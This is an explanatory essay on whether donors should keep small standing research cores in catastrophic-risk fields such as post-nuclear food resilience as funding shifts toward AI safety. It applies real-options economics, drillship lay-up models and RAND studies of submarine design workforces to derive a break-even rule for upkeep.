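# Keeping a Minimum Standing Capacity in Catastrophic-Risk Fields

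## The choice between closing a field and keeping a core

A catastrophic-risk field is a group of researchers, officials and organisations working to prevent, or prepare for, a disaster that could kill a large share of humanity. Such fields exist for nuclear war, severe pandemics and a worldwide failure of the food supply, and private donors fund part of the work. Some of these donors now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a few years. A donor with that view who supports, say, research on feeding people after a nuclear war has three choices. The donor can keep funding the field in full, cut it back to a core, or close it and spend the money elsewhere, most likely on AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm. A core is a small group of people, with their data and working relationships,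 from which the field could grow again.

In 2025, a funder's decision of this kind affected the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or a collapse of infrastructure. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, its co-founder Denkenberger (2025) wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supplied most of ALLFED's money for years, had shifted its priorities toward AI safety. He asked for $800,000 over the year to avoid halving the budget. In November, ALLFED (2025) reported that it had halved its programmes and its team, and that keeping the core team and the most important projects for another year would take about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders. Both sums come from a charity appealing for donations, so they are only a rough guide to scale. No one knows whether half of the old team is enough to rebuild the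 field.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, said in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would do "little to no investigation" into careers in causes other than AI. It would keep its existing articles online and continue to list jobs outside AI, with a higher bar for inclusion. It accepted that those causes would become more neglected. Old articles that nobody is assigned to revise are an archive rather than a core, because a core needs people.

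### The terms

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) says that a global catastrophic risk is commonly defined as the risk that a significant fraction of all humans die, or that well-being falls significantly on a global scale. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad, such as a permanent global collapse. The US Congress uses a looser definition, reproduced by AEI, a Washington think tank, which covers any event that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Congress asked for an assessment of six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The question of closing a field because of AI can arise for all of these except AI itself.

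AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes one method, which is to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need and then extrapolate past progress to a date. These estimates change over time. For example, 80,000 Hours first justified its new strategy on the grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, could arrive by 2030. It changed the wording to "within the next decade" after January 2026. Its staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. A shift of that size matters to a donor deciding about a field whose projects take five or ten years.

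Upkeep is the yearly cost of keeping a core, and in a research field most of it is salaries. ALLFED puts the cost of one full-time researcher with support at about $80,000, so the extra $400,000 it asked for would pay for about five researchers.

Recall is the decision to expand a reduced or closed field again. A donor who never said beforehand what evidence would justify recall can put it off indefinitely. A reader using the name untanglerfish raised this with 80,000 Hours and suggested that it publicly commit to returning to a broader set of causes if, for instance, AI investment fell below a stated sum per year or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had been less specific, saying that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course.

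A core kept for a possible recall is a real option, meaning that the holder pays for the ability to take or decline a practical action later, when they know more. A builder who pays each year to keep a planning permit in force holds one. The fee keeps construction possible while the housing market becomes clearer, without committing the builder to it. For a core, upkeep is the fee and recall is the construction. Roughly, the option is worth holding if the expected saving at recall exceeds the upkeep. A donor who would never recall the field gets no option value from a core, however cheap it is. Such a donor might still pay for one because of the work it does in the meantime. A nuclear war could come before any recall, and even a few people with a plan would then be useful.

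### What a field's capacity consists of

Most catastrophic-risk fields own little equipment. Their main assets are specialists, data, models, and relationships with officials, laboratories and counterparts abroad.

Much of the skill is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes up a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so documents alone are not enough to pass it on. For example, an analyst of nuclear risk may have to judge how close a state is to building a bomb. Published sources describe what an enrichment plant contains, but analysts learn to judge how long an inexperienced team would need to get one working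 largely from colleagues who have followed earlier programmes. If the last of those colleagues leaves, the next analyst still has the reports but has to learn the rest from scratch.

Catastrophic-risk fields can be small. Jehn and colleagues searched a large open catalogue of research for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and found around 150 a year across all hazards, with a small subset of authors writing many of the articles. The search would have missed most ordinary epidemiology and arms-control research, which doesn't use those terms, and it included some documents that mention them only in passing. The results still suggest that losing a handful of specialists could matter a good deal.

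Researchers can also move between hazards. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose while every other topic in the same survey stayed flat or fell, and Jehn and colleagues think the most likely reason is that researchers turned to COVID-19. A donor who needs to rebuild a field might therefore find some of the staff in related fields, at least where the skills carry over, but work in those fields seems to have suffered when researchers left in 2020.

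Data and models need curating because the world they describe changes. In food resilience, for example, ALLFED's median case is a war between NATO and Russia that puts about 30 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The colder, darker climate cuts crop yields by about 35%. Between a third and a half of world industry is disrupted, which cuts yields by about another 20% through the loss of farm inputs such as fertiliser, and trade breaks down widely. Together, the two yield losses would leave roughly half of a normal harvest. These figures depend on assumptions about arsenals, targets, crops, factories and trade routes, and someone has to keep updating them and remember why a modeller preferred one source to another. After ten years without maintenance, the model might still run, but its results would be out of date.

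Relationships are harder to see in a budget. Denkenberger writes that in 2024 ALLFED helped the governments of the United Kingdom and Argentina, and the Swedish presidency of the Nordic Council, prepare for abrupt shocks to the food supply. Besides documents, such work leaves officials who know whom to call and have some reason to trust the answer. Officials change posts, so these contacts lapse unless someone renews them. A new team could inherit the list of names but would have to earn the trust again.

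### The case for each side

The case for closing a field starts with how much depends on AI. In *Longtermists should work on AI*, Campos and Ace (2022) write for people who place most moral value in the far future, and they argue that advanced AI will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad. They reject spreading effort over several causes like an investment portfolio. In their view, that makes sense when the causes are comparable or when each further dollar spent on the best cause buys less than the one before. They think no other cause has stakes as large as AI's, and that the returns on AI work are so high that it stays well ahead of the second-best cause even as they decline. They also doubt that a pandemic or a nuclear war would kill everyone. Others add that AI work needs the money now. 80,000 Hours sees a window for influencing AGI before laws and norms settle. Coefficient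 Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has called for more donors to enter AI safety, citing among other things that GPT-5 reached OpenAI's own "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. On this view, keeping a core means spending money every year to be able to rebuild a field that may never be needed again, and it occupies capable people whom AI safety could employ. If AI then does the field's research better than its staff could, or causes a disaster that makes the research irrelevant, the money spent on the core will have achieved very little.

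Keeping a core is compatible with giving AI most of the money. Denkenberger has always said that AI safety should get more in total than resilience, but he thinks the next dollar does comparable good in resilience, which has so little. He estimates that ALLFED's yearly needs are less than 1% of what the effective altruism community, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good with their resources, spends on AI safety. Nuclear security is a larger field but still small for its subject; an earlier estimate by Ben Todd, in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, put its philanthropic funding at perhaps $30 million in total. Denkenberger adds that AI may make the other hazards worse, by raising tensions between nuclear powers, by making it easier to engineer a pandemic, or through cyberattacks that cut off electricity and then food. The AI timelines may also be wrong,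 and 80,000 Hours itself describes its change of strategy as a bet that might fail. If AI comes late, a donor who kept five people can hire others to join them, instead of having to persuade people who took other jobs years ago, or newcomers, to restart the field.

### Why look at submarines and vaccine plants

This dispute is partly about AI and partly about organisations, specifically how long a closed field takes to rebuild and how much of that time a core would save. Catastrophic-risk fields have little experience of their own on the organisational questions. Jehn and colleagues recount that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and that "global catastrophic risk" came into wider use after a book he co-edited in 2008. A field has therefore had few years in which to close, stay closed for a while and come back.

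Governments and manufacturers have faced a similar problem for longer. They hold skills or plant that took years to build, the orders stop, and nobody can say when they will resume. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* examines a period when the US Navy, for the first time, expected to have no new nuclear submarine to design for what could be several years. The worry was that the designers' skills would atrophy and that the next submarine would cost more, arrive later and carry more risk. The report proposed either starting the next design early and stretching it out, or paying for more designers than the current work required. In Britain, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised the Ministry of Defence to retain a "design core" of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through periods of low demand,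 which is the same idea as keeping a core in a catastrophic-risk field. Planners gave this advice in advance, and only the later history of the shipyards can show whether it was good.

Examples from other industries shed light on different parts of the problem. If an aircraft maker stores a production line's tools but lets the workforce go, a later restart would show how much the tools were worth without the people. A contract to keep a vaccine plant ready between pandemics shows what upkeep costs, and a real emergency tests whether the plant can deliver. Military and medical reserves, unlike the aircraft maker, keep trained people, who have other jobs, for a fraction of a full salary.

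None of these is a research field, which affects what a donor can borrow from them. Much of a factory's capacity is in its machines, while nearly all of a research field's capacity is in its people. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of people with the loss of equipment in German science, where the Nazi government dismissed scientists and bombs later destroyed buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of the scientists lowered research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results normally vary), and output was still lower in the long run. Losing 10% of the physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. A purge is harsher than the end of a grant, since few of its victims could simply return when conditions improved. Science in the 1930s also relied less on expensive equipment than much of it does today,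 but researchers who model harvests or follow weapons programmes likewise need little beyond computers and data. A donor who copied the aircraft maker by storing the field's files and software would be saving the part that is easiest to replace.

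## What a standing core is worth as an option

A donor who can close a field and reopen it later faces much the same choice as a firm that can stop and restart production. Starting costs the firm money it never gets back, demand may rise or fall, and waiting brings information. Economists solved the firm's problem decades ago, and with some changes, a donor can use their solution to work out how likely recall must be before a core is worth its upkeep.

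### When a firm should start and stop

The standard model comes from the economist Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). A firm can make one unit of a product a year. It pays a one-off cost to start producing and a running cost while it produces, and it sells at a market price that changes by random percentages.

At any moment the firm is either idle or active. An idle firm earns nothing but has the option to pay the entry cost and become active. An active firm earns the price less the running cost and has the option to stop at any time. Exercising one option gives the firm the other, so the value of each state depends on that of the other state, and Dixit had to value both at once.

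The solution is a pair of trigger prices. An idle firm should enter when the price rises to H, and an active firm should leave when it falls to a lower price, L. Let V₀(P) be the value of the idle firm when the price is P, V₁(P) the value of the active firm, and k the entry cost. If leaving is free, V₁(H) − V₀(H) must equal k and V₁(L) must equal V₀(L), so that a firm gains exactly what it pays when it switches. Any pair of triggers can meet these two conditions. The best pair also makes the slopes of V₀ and V₁ equal at both triggers, because if the slopes differed, the firm could do better by switching slightly earlier or later.

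Dixit's central case has a running cost of 1, an entry cost of 4, an interest rate of 2.5%, and a price with no trend and a volatility of 10%, so it typically moves by about a tenth over a year. A firm that ignored uncertainty would enter once the price covered the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, 1 + 0.025 × 4 = 1.10, and would leave once the price fell below 1. The best policy is to enter at 1.4667, a third above 1.10, and to stay until the price falls to 0.7657, accepting losses of up to 23% of the running cost.

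The gap exists because a firm may regret entering or closing. A firm that enters at 1.10 may find the price at 0.95 a year later, after spending 4 to enter. By waiting, it gives up some profit if the price rises but avoids a wasted investment if the price falls. Similar reasoning keeps a loss-making firm open, because closing ends the losses but means paying another 4 to re-enter if the price recovers. Larger price swings make both regrets more likely, which widens the gap. Doubling the volatility to 20% in the same equations moves the entry trigger to about 1.78 and the exit trigger to about 0.655.

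Even small entry costs matter. Cutting the entry cost to a tenth, or 0.4, narrows the gap between the triggers by only 58%. The triggers are then about 1.17 and 0.87, where the simple rule would give 1.01 and 1. Similarly, Alizadeh, Strandenes and Thanopoulou (2017), in *Capacity adjustment decisions in the service industry under stochastic revenue*, report that the gap in Jan Mossin's older model of shipping grows with the cube root of the one-off costs, so those costs have to fall to an eighth before the gap halves.

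Between the triggers, the right action depends on what the firm is already doing. At a price of 1, an active firm should stay open and an idle one should stay closed. If the price rises from 1 to 1.5 and then falls back, a firm that entered on the way up will still be operating. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect does not reverse when its cause does. A donor who would not found a food-resilience field today may therefore still be right to keep funding an existing one. Likewise, a donor who has closed a field should need stronger evidence to reopen it than they would have needed to keep it going.

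No donor could calculate such triggers exactly. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal 2001) shows how much a mistake would cost by valuing the firm for any pair of triggers, not only the best one. In its examples with high switching costs, a badly chosen entry trigger greatly reduces the firm's value when volatility is 5%, but much less when it is 20%. A volatile price soon reaches the right trigger anyway, so the firm loses little time through the error. By the same logic, a donor whose estimate of a field's importance changes quickly needs only a roughly right threshold for recall. If evidence builds up slowly, a threshold set slightly too high could delay recall by years.

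### Adding an idle state

Dixit assumed that an investment "rusts" as soon as the firm abandons it, so a firm that returns must pay the full entry cost again. He also remarked that many investments need some minimum scale of operation to prevent rusting. A standing core is meant to be that minimum for a field.

In chapter 7 of *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Robert Pindyck added a state between active and closed. A firm can lay up its plant, pay yearly upkeep well below the running cost, and reactivate the plant later for less than a new one would cost. The model then has four triggers, for building, laying up, reactivating and scrapping. For a field, full funding corresponds to running the plant, and keeping a core corresponds to laying it up. Recall corresponds to reactivating the plant, and closure to scrapping it.

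Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, applied this model to large drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. After the oil price crashed in 2014, owners idled almost half of the world's drillships. A new one costs about $346.5 million to build and $45.6 million a year, or $125,000 a day, to run. Laying it up costs $2 million once and then $5.5 million a year. Reactivating it costs $60 million, and scrapping it brings in about $30.7 million. Owners rent the ships out by the day, and the day rate plays the part of Dixit's price. Martin and Brandão put its volatility at 36% a year and obtained these triggers:

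| Decision | Day rate at which it becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Build a new ship | $384,065 or more |
| Reactivate a laid-up ship | $202,802 or more |
| Lay up a running ship | $69,025 or less |
| Scrap a laid-up ship | $61,233 or less |

In December 2018 the average day rate, adjusted for time without work, was $113,750, which was less than the cost of running a ship. At that rate, owners should keep a ship running at a loss if it is already in service, but leave it idle if it is already laid up.

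The model also gives the value of a laid-up ship. At the 2018 rate, a company that has no ship but can order one at any time is worth $287.4 million, because rates might one day soar. A company with a laid-up ship is worth $341.5 million, so the ship adds about $54 million, which is more than its scrap value. Similarly, a donor can always try to start a field from nothing, so a core is worth only what it adds to that possibility.

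Idling a ship is better than running it when the expected losses from carrying on exceed the upkeep plus the cost of laying up and reactivating. Idling is better than scrapping when a recovery is likely enough, and a new ship expensive enough, to justify the upkeep. For the drillship, idling beats scrapping by a fairly small margin. If the other costs stay the same, an owner should scrap once upkeep exceeds about $7 million a year, reactivation costs more than about $85 million, or scrapping brings in close to $55 million. That limits upkeep to about 15% of the running cost and reactivation to about a quarter of the price of a new ship. A field would have different limits, but these suggest that a reduced field can be too expensive to count as idle. When ALLFED halved its team, for example, it was still spending a large share of its old budget, so the work the remaining staff do now has to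 provide most of the justification for that spending.

Idling is also worthwhile only if future rates are uncertain enough. Martin and Brandão found that laying up makes sense only when volatility is above roughly 30% a year. Alizadeh and colleagues explain that when rates hardly move, a large recovery is too unlikely to be worth waiting for. *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit* (Guerra, Kort and colleagues, 2018) similarly shows, in a more general model, that idling is optimal only if both the uncertainty and the upward trend in the price are large enough. The drillship figures may overstate the value of idling, because the valuation sets the interest rate equal to the ship's assumed payout. This assumes no trend, but day rates fell by about 14% a year between 2011 and 2018. An owner who expected the decline to continue would scrap sooner. Likewise, a donor who is confident that a field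 will only lose importance has little reason to keep a core.

The expected length of the wait matters too. In a worked example by Alizadeh and colleagues, a tanker owner keeps sailing if a slump is expected to last less than three months, lays the ship up if it is expected to last three to seven months, and sells or scraps it if longer. These thresholds vary with the owner's cash and the ship's age. Actual behaviour fits this part of the theory reasonably well. In yearly data from 1983 to 2013, owners laid up fewer tankers when freight rates tended to return to normal faster. Volatility had no clear effect, although 31 observations are too few to rule one out.

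Sometimes it is best to delay the choice between idling and closing. Guerra and colleagues describe a range of prices, just above the exit trigger, in which the firm should keep operating at a loss. If the price then falls, the firm should close for good. If it rises, the firm should idle the plant, because a recovery has become likely enough to justify the upkeep. *An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon* (Zervos, Oliveira and Duckworth, 2016) solves a more general version of Dixit and Pindyck's problem and finds the same kind of range. The range exists because idling is partly reversible and closing is final, so information about which is right is valuable. A donor could likewise fund a field in full for another year before deciding. That year costs much more than a year of upkeep, so it is only worth paying for if the donor expects to learn something.

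Owners can also choose how to idle a ship. In "warm stacking" they keep some of the crew and keep the ship close to ready, while in "cold stacking" they dismiss everyone and store the ship as cheaply as possible. Warm stacking costs more each year but less to reverse. Martin and Brandão modelled only cold stacking, although 34 of the 52 drillships laid up at the end of 2018 were warm-stacked. A core is closer to warm stacking, whereas the cold-stacked equivalent of a research field would be an archive with no staff.

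### A rule for a field

A field has no day rate, so a donor cannot use these triggers directly. A simpler calculation leaves out the price and keeps the chance of recall. Let m be the yearly upkeep of the core, p the chance in any given year that the donor recalls the field, and S the money and time the core saves at recall compared with starting from nothing, with the time converted to money.

Suppose that p and S stay the same from year to year. Keeping the core for a year costs m and brings a chance p of saving S, so the expected saving is p × S. The donor should keep the core if

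p × S > m.

Two quantities seem to be missing. One is the discount rate, r, by which money counts for less the later it comes. The other is q, the yearly chance that the field becomes pointless and the donor drops it, for instance because a new technology removes the hazard. Both reduce the value of later savings, so one might naturally expect them to count against the core.

They cancel because they reduce later upkeep by the same proportion. The donor stops paying when the field is dropped, and also at recall, when the core's salaries become part of the field's ordinary budget. The arrangement therefore ends at a combined rate of p + q a year, and discounting adds r. If time runs continuously, the expected total of all future upkeep, in today's money, is m / (r + p + q). The expected saving is p × S / (r + p + q). Subtracting one from the other gives the value of the core:

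(p × S − m) / (r + p + q).

The denominator affects the size of the value but not whether it is positive. A high chance that the field will become pointless brings the core's value closer to zero, whether that value is positive or negative.

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A core costs $3 million a year. Rebuilding the field from nothing would cost $60 million more than expanding the core and would take four years longer. The donor would pay $20 million for each year sooner that the field is working, so S is $60 million plus four times $20 million, or $140 million. The core breaks even if the annual chance of recall is 3 ÷ 140, or about 2.1%, which is roughly a one-in-five chance over ten years if nothing else ends the arrangement first.

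With a 3% chance of recall, a 5% discount rate and a 5% yearly chance that the field becomes pointless, the expected upkeep is $23.1 million and the expected saving is $32.3 million, so the core has a net value of about $9.2 million. If the yearly chance that the field becomes pointless is 20%, the expected upkeep falls to $10.7 million and the expected saving to $15 million. The core is still worth keeping, but its net value falls to about $4.3 million.

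The discount rate and the chance that the field becomes pointless still affect the break-even chance, because they lower S. The four years that the core saves come after the recall, and the field might become pointless during them. If the discount rate is 5% and the chance that the field becomes pointless is 10% a year, the four years are worth about $60 million instead of $80 million, S falls to about $120 million, and the break-even chance rises to 2.5%. The effect would be stronger for a field that takes ten years to rebuild, because most of what a core saves would then be time.

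The cost of a year's delay is the least reliable number in the calculation because no market sets it, and two sensible donors could easily differ by a factor of ten. S is $260 million if a year's delay costs $50 million, but only the $60 million cost of rebuilding if delay costs nothing.

A core usually does some useful work while it waits, and the value of that work should be subtracted from the upkeep, m. But $3 million spent now on AI safety might do more good than $3 million saved years later, after a recall. A donor who thinks a dollar is worth three times as much today should multiply m by three. This is how the rule accounts for Campos and Ace's argument that returns on AI work are far higher than elsewhere. The table changes one assumption at a time.

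| Assumption | Upkeep counted | S | Break-even chance of recall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base illustration | $3m | $140m | 2.1% |
| Delay costs nothing | $3m | $60m | 5.0% |
| A year's delay costs $50m | $3m | $260m | 1.2% |
| Saved years reduced by 15% a year | $3m | $120m | 2.5% |
| Core does $1m of useful work a year | $2m | $140m | 1.4% |
| A dollar now is worth three after recall | $9m | $140m | 6.4% |

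A much smaller core can break even on much smaller savings. At the same 2.1% chance of recall, a core with an upkeep of $400,000, the extra sum ALLFED asked for, breaks even if S is about $19 million. A core that small may also save less, and how S changes with the core's size would have to be estimated separately.

The rule resembles a shipping calculation published by Arnljot Strømme Svendsen in 1956 and described by Alizadeh and colleagues. A shipowner divides the one-off costs of laying up a ship and bringing it back by the number of days it is likely to stay idle, then adds the result to the daily upkeep. If recall has a constant yearly chance p, the expected wait is 1/p years, and dividing S by that wait gives p × S. The one-off costs count against laying up a ship, whereas S counts in favour of keeping a core, because the donor avoids that cost.

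The discount rate matters again for a ship, though, because a ship can be sold. An owner who keeps a laid-up ship gives up the interest on its scrap value every year. Closing a field leaves little to sell apart from some computers and perhaps an office lease. It also frees the staff for other work, but m already includes their salaries.

The rule also depends on p staying constant. Suppose there is no chance of recall for five years and a 5% chance every year after that. A donor who looked only one year ahead would close the field, because the expected saving in the first year is zero. But if the discount rate and the chance that the field becomes pointless add up to 10%, the donor comes out $4.4 million ahead by keeping the core, because the first five years of upkeep cost $11.8 million in today's money and the later years are worth $16.2 million. If the two add up to 20%, the donor loses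 about $3.6 million by keeping it. The two rates no longer cancel because upkeep comes first and savings come later. Different AI timelines imply different paths for p, and in some of them the chance of recall lies mostly in the future.

The rule also doesn't allow for a core that decays. If the members leave and the donor notices, the payments and the chance of any saving both end, so the loss cancels in the same way as q. Unnoticed decay is worse because S shrinks while m does not. A donor might pay $3 million a year for people who have lost touch with officials and no longer update their models. The donor may learn this only at recall, because the only full test of a core is to try expanding it, whereas an owner can send someone to inspect a laid-up ship.

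### How well a field fits the model

Shipowners can all look up the same day rate, but donors have only their own estimates of what a field is worth, and these can differ enormously. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives an example from the grant-making of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's own estimate for campaigns against caging hens worked out at about one cent for the equivalent of a year of hen life. The hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as much as a human's, and none if hens do not suffer in a way that matters morally. Nuclear risk and food resilience raise similar disputes, since the value of work on them depends partly on how much weight a donor gives to the far future.

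A donor's changing estimate also differs from a volatile price. Option value comes from being able to act on what one learns. When the day rate doubles, the owner of a drillship can earn twice as much. A donor's estimate might double because of new evidence, or because a new director has different tastes. Keeping a core for changes in taste would let the donor switch back and forth at some expense without doing any more good. The p in the rule should therefore count only recalls that the donor would still endorse after looking at the evidence.

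Economists have also studied services for which nobody sells the option of later use. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the idea to Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 imagined a private park of giant sequoias that loses money on its visitors. Many people who never visit would pay something to keep the chance of visiting later, but the owner has no way to charge them, so the park may close even though it is worth keeping. For this demand to be significant, Reiling and Anderson say, people must be unsure whether they will want the service, be unable to store it, and have no good substitute, and restarting it must be extremely expensive.

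A catastrophic-risk field meets the first condition easily. It meets the second in part, since tacit skill cannot be stored the way reports and software can. The third is doubtful where researchers in neighbouring fields could take over, as many seem to have done for pandemics in 2020. Whether a field meets the fourth, high restart costs, depends largely on the field. The economist Millard Long objected to this condition, arguing that high restart costs make it more important to decide correctly but create no extra demand. Reiling and Anderson side with Weisbrod, because if restarting were cheap, nobody would need to pay in advance. The break-even rule supports their view, since an S near zero makes any upkeep a waste.

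The park also raises the problem of who should pay, because each person who values the option can leave the cost to others. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, found flaws in Weisbrod's analysis but kept the idea for this reason. A core for pandemic research would help every government and donor that might later want the field, so each has a reason to let another fund it. The drillship model leaves this out because it assumes a single firm whose opportunity no rival can take. A donor's contribution isn't needed to preserve the core if another funder would keep it anyway, but if nobody else will, the combined benefit to everyone may justify a core that no single donor would choose to pay for.

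Reiling and Anderson ask whether a project that destroys something with option value also produces something with option value, which helps the case for closing. Money moved from a nuclear-risk field to AI safety also pays to train people and build relationships that could prove useful in ways nobody foresees. A donor who credits the core with option value but gives none to the alternative biases the comparison toward keeping the core.

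Finally, a core has option value only if the donor might later scale the field back up. Karnofsky argues that capacity in several causes has option value because a funder's views may change over ten years, and the funder could then "quickly and significantly ramp up" its support. The same essay describes people who would focus on the far future even if they thought the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because the stakes are so high if the arguments are right. Karnofsky suggests that such people seem to have no realistic chance of changing their minds. Donors who feel this way about AI are unlikely ever to scale another field back up.

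Even an open-minded donor may fail to act on good evidence for recall. A shipowner makes money by reactivating a ship at the right time and loses business to competitors by waiting too long, but a donor who ignores the evidence loses nothing personally. The donor may also have hired staff for the new cause by then, and they may not want their budget cut. The p in the rule is therefore the chance that the donor actually expands the field, which can be much lower than the chance that expansion would be justified. If the evidence would justify recall with a chance of 5% a year, but the donor would act on it only one time in three, p is about 1.7%. In the base illustration, that is below the 2.1% needed to justify the core, while a donor certain to act would have a p of 5%, well above the threshold.

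## Submarine designers kept on through a gap in work

To use the break-even rule, a donor needs an estimate of what a core would save at recall. The US Navy paid for such an estimate before its first gap in submarine design, which would begin once designers finished the Virginia class of attack submarines. In 2005 it asked RAND, a US research institute, whether the shipyards should keep some of their designers through the gap. RAND published its answer in *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007).

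The next job was fairly predictable, because submarines wear out. The Ohio class, which carries ballistic missiles, would begin retiring in 2029, and because a submarine takes about seven years to build, the Navy planned to order the first replacement in 2022. Recent classes had taken about 15 years from the first concepts to delivery, so design would have to start in 2014. RAND assumed the design would take as much work as the Virginia class's, about 35 million hours. Only two shipyards, Electric Boat and Northrop Grumman Newport News, had designed classes of nuclear submarines.

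### How the model works

RAND compared two policies. Under "doing nothing", a shipyard cuts its design staff as the work runs out and rebuilds when the new design begins. Under "doing something", it cuts only to a chosen number and keeps that many until the new work arrives. Keeping staff means paying salaries during the gap, while rebuilding means paying for severance, recruitment and training, and the work goes more slowly later on.

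A computer simulation works out the consequences one quarter at a time. It groups the staff by skill, age and experience. In each quarter some people retire, some leave for other jobs, and the rest gain experience. The shipyard then hires or dismisses people according to the work due. New hires get less done than experienced staff, so the work completed depends on the staff's experience as well as their number. Unfinished work carries over to the next quarter. The simulation calculates the delay as how much longer than planned the shipyard takes to clear the backlog. RAND then added 1% to the cost of the design for every 1% it ran late.

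The limit on hiring has the largest effect on the delay. A shipyard with W people can hire at most g × W a year, where g is the largest fraction of its current staff it can absorb as new hires, partly because experienced staff have to train the newcomers. A small team can therefore add only a few people at first. If g is 25% and nobody leaves, a team of 50 needs about three years to reach 100, a team of 25 needs about six, and a team of 10 needs about ten.

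RAND illustrated this with a ten-year design job that needs 100 people at its peak. In this example, recruits start at half the productivity of experienced staff and take eight years to catch up. 3% of the staff leave each year, and hiring is limited to 25%. The table compares each case with keeping all 100 people and leaves out the salaries paid during the gap.

| Staff kept, as a share of the later peak | Extra cost of the new design | Extra time |
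|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4% | none |
| 50% | 9% | none |
| 25% | 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% |

The cost rises steadily as the core shrinks, but the delay stays small until the core falls well below half of the peak, and then grows quickly. This example counts time in whole years, so a delay listed as "none" could still be some months long. When RAND allowed the workforce to grow by more than 50% a year, the size of the core hardly affected the schedule. A research field that can quickly hire trained people from neighbouring fields would likewise save little time by keeping a core, but a field where newcomers need years to become useful would save more.

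### What keeping designers would save

For the real shipyards, RAND assumed that one of them would do the whole design. These are the results for a start in 2014.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after doing nothing | about 3 years | about 7 years |
| Cheapest number of people to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of the extra staff during the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
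| Cost of the gap and the new design with that core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the new design after doing nothing | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from the core | 10% | 36% |

Newport News would have done worse without a core largely because its other big project, the design of a new aircraft carrier, was due to end around 2015, leaving it with fewer people from whom to rebuild. The two shipyards also had different rates of hiring, attrition and productivity.

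The study's detailed results show that the 800 people at Electric Boat are the total, although its summary calls them "extra". The charts plot the "total workforce maintained", and RAND's research brief says that the figure includes the people needed for the remaining work. The cost of the gap also fits this reading. It covers about 3,000 person-years, or a little over 400 people a year for seven years, and the shipyard's known work never needed fewer than about 400 people. When that work was at its lowest, roughly half of the 800 would have had no assigned work.

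In the simulation, savings at Electric Boat rose as the shipyard kept more people than its known work required, peaked at 800, and disappeared only at about 1,400. Smaller cores therefore also saved money, but less. RAND estimated that a complete design takes 15,000 to 20,000 person-years, an average of 1,000 to 1,300 people over 15 years, so a core of 800 was at least 60% of the average team. When the later job is large and has a fixed deadline, a handful of experts cannot grow into a full team in time.

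Whether the core is worth its cost depends on how likely an order is. At Electric Boat, $600 million of upkeep cuts the cost of the new design from $3.9 billion to $2.9 billion. If the Navy had to pay for the whole gap before learning whether the order would come, the core would be worth its cost only if the chance of an order was above 60%. At Newport News, $900 million of upkeep saves $3 billion, so the threshold is 30%. These thresholds count a delay only as extra labour, and they would be lower if the Navy put a value on having the submarine years sooner. The chance of an order to replace ageing missile submarines was probably above both thresholds. A one-in-five chance that a catastrophic-risk field would be needed again is below both thresholds. A core in that field would not be worth its cost unless rebuilding the field from nothing cost far more relative to its upkeep or the delay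 did great harm.

RAND repeated the calculation with start dates from 2009 to 2018 and with 30% more or less design work.

| Start of design | Electric Boat: people to keep | Saving | Newport News: people to keep | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 800–1,150 | 0–14% | 850–1,400 | 2–17% |
| 2014 | 550–1,000 | 10–14% | 700–1,200 | 36–42% |
| 2018 | 550–1,000 | 28–31% | 700–1,200 | 41–46% |

The best number of designers to keep through a gap depends mainly on the size of the next job. For most start dates, 30% more design work calls for keeping about 30% more people. The length of the gap matters much less. With a workload like the Virginia class's, the best number at Electric Boat is between 750 and 850 for every start date. However, each additional year of waiting adds about $100 million to the cost of the gap at Electric Boat and $150 million at Newport News.

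The core saves a larger share of the cost when the wait is longer. By 2018 the shipyards would have finished more of their other work and let more people go, so rebuilding would start with fewer people. This assumes the order is certain. If each extra year also brought a chance that the Navy would cancel the submarine, a long wait could weaken the case for keeping the core, as it does for keeping an idle tanker.

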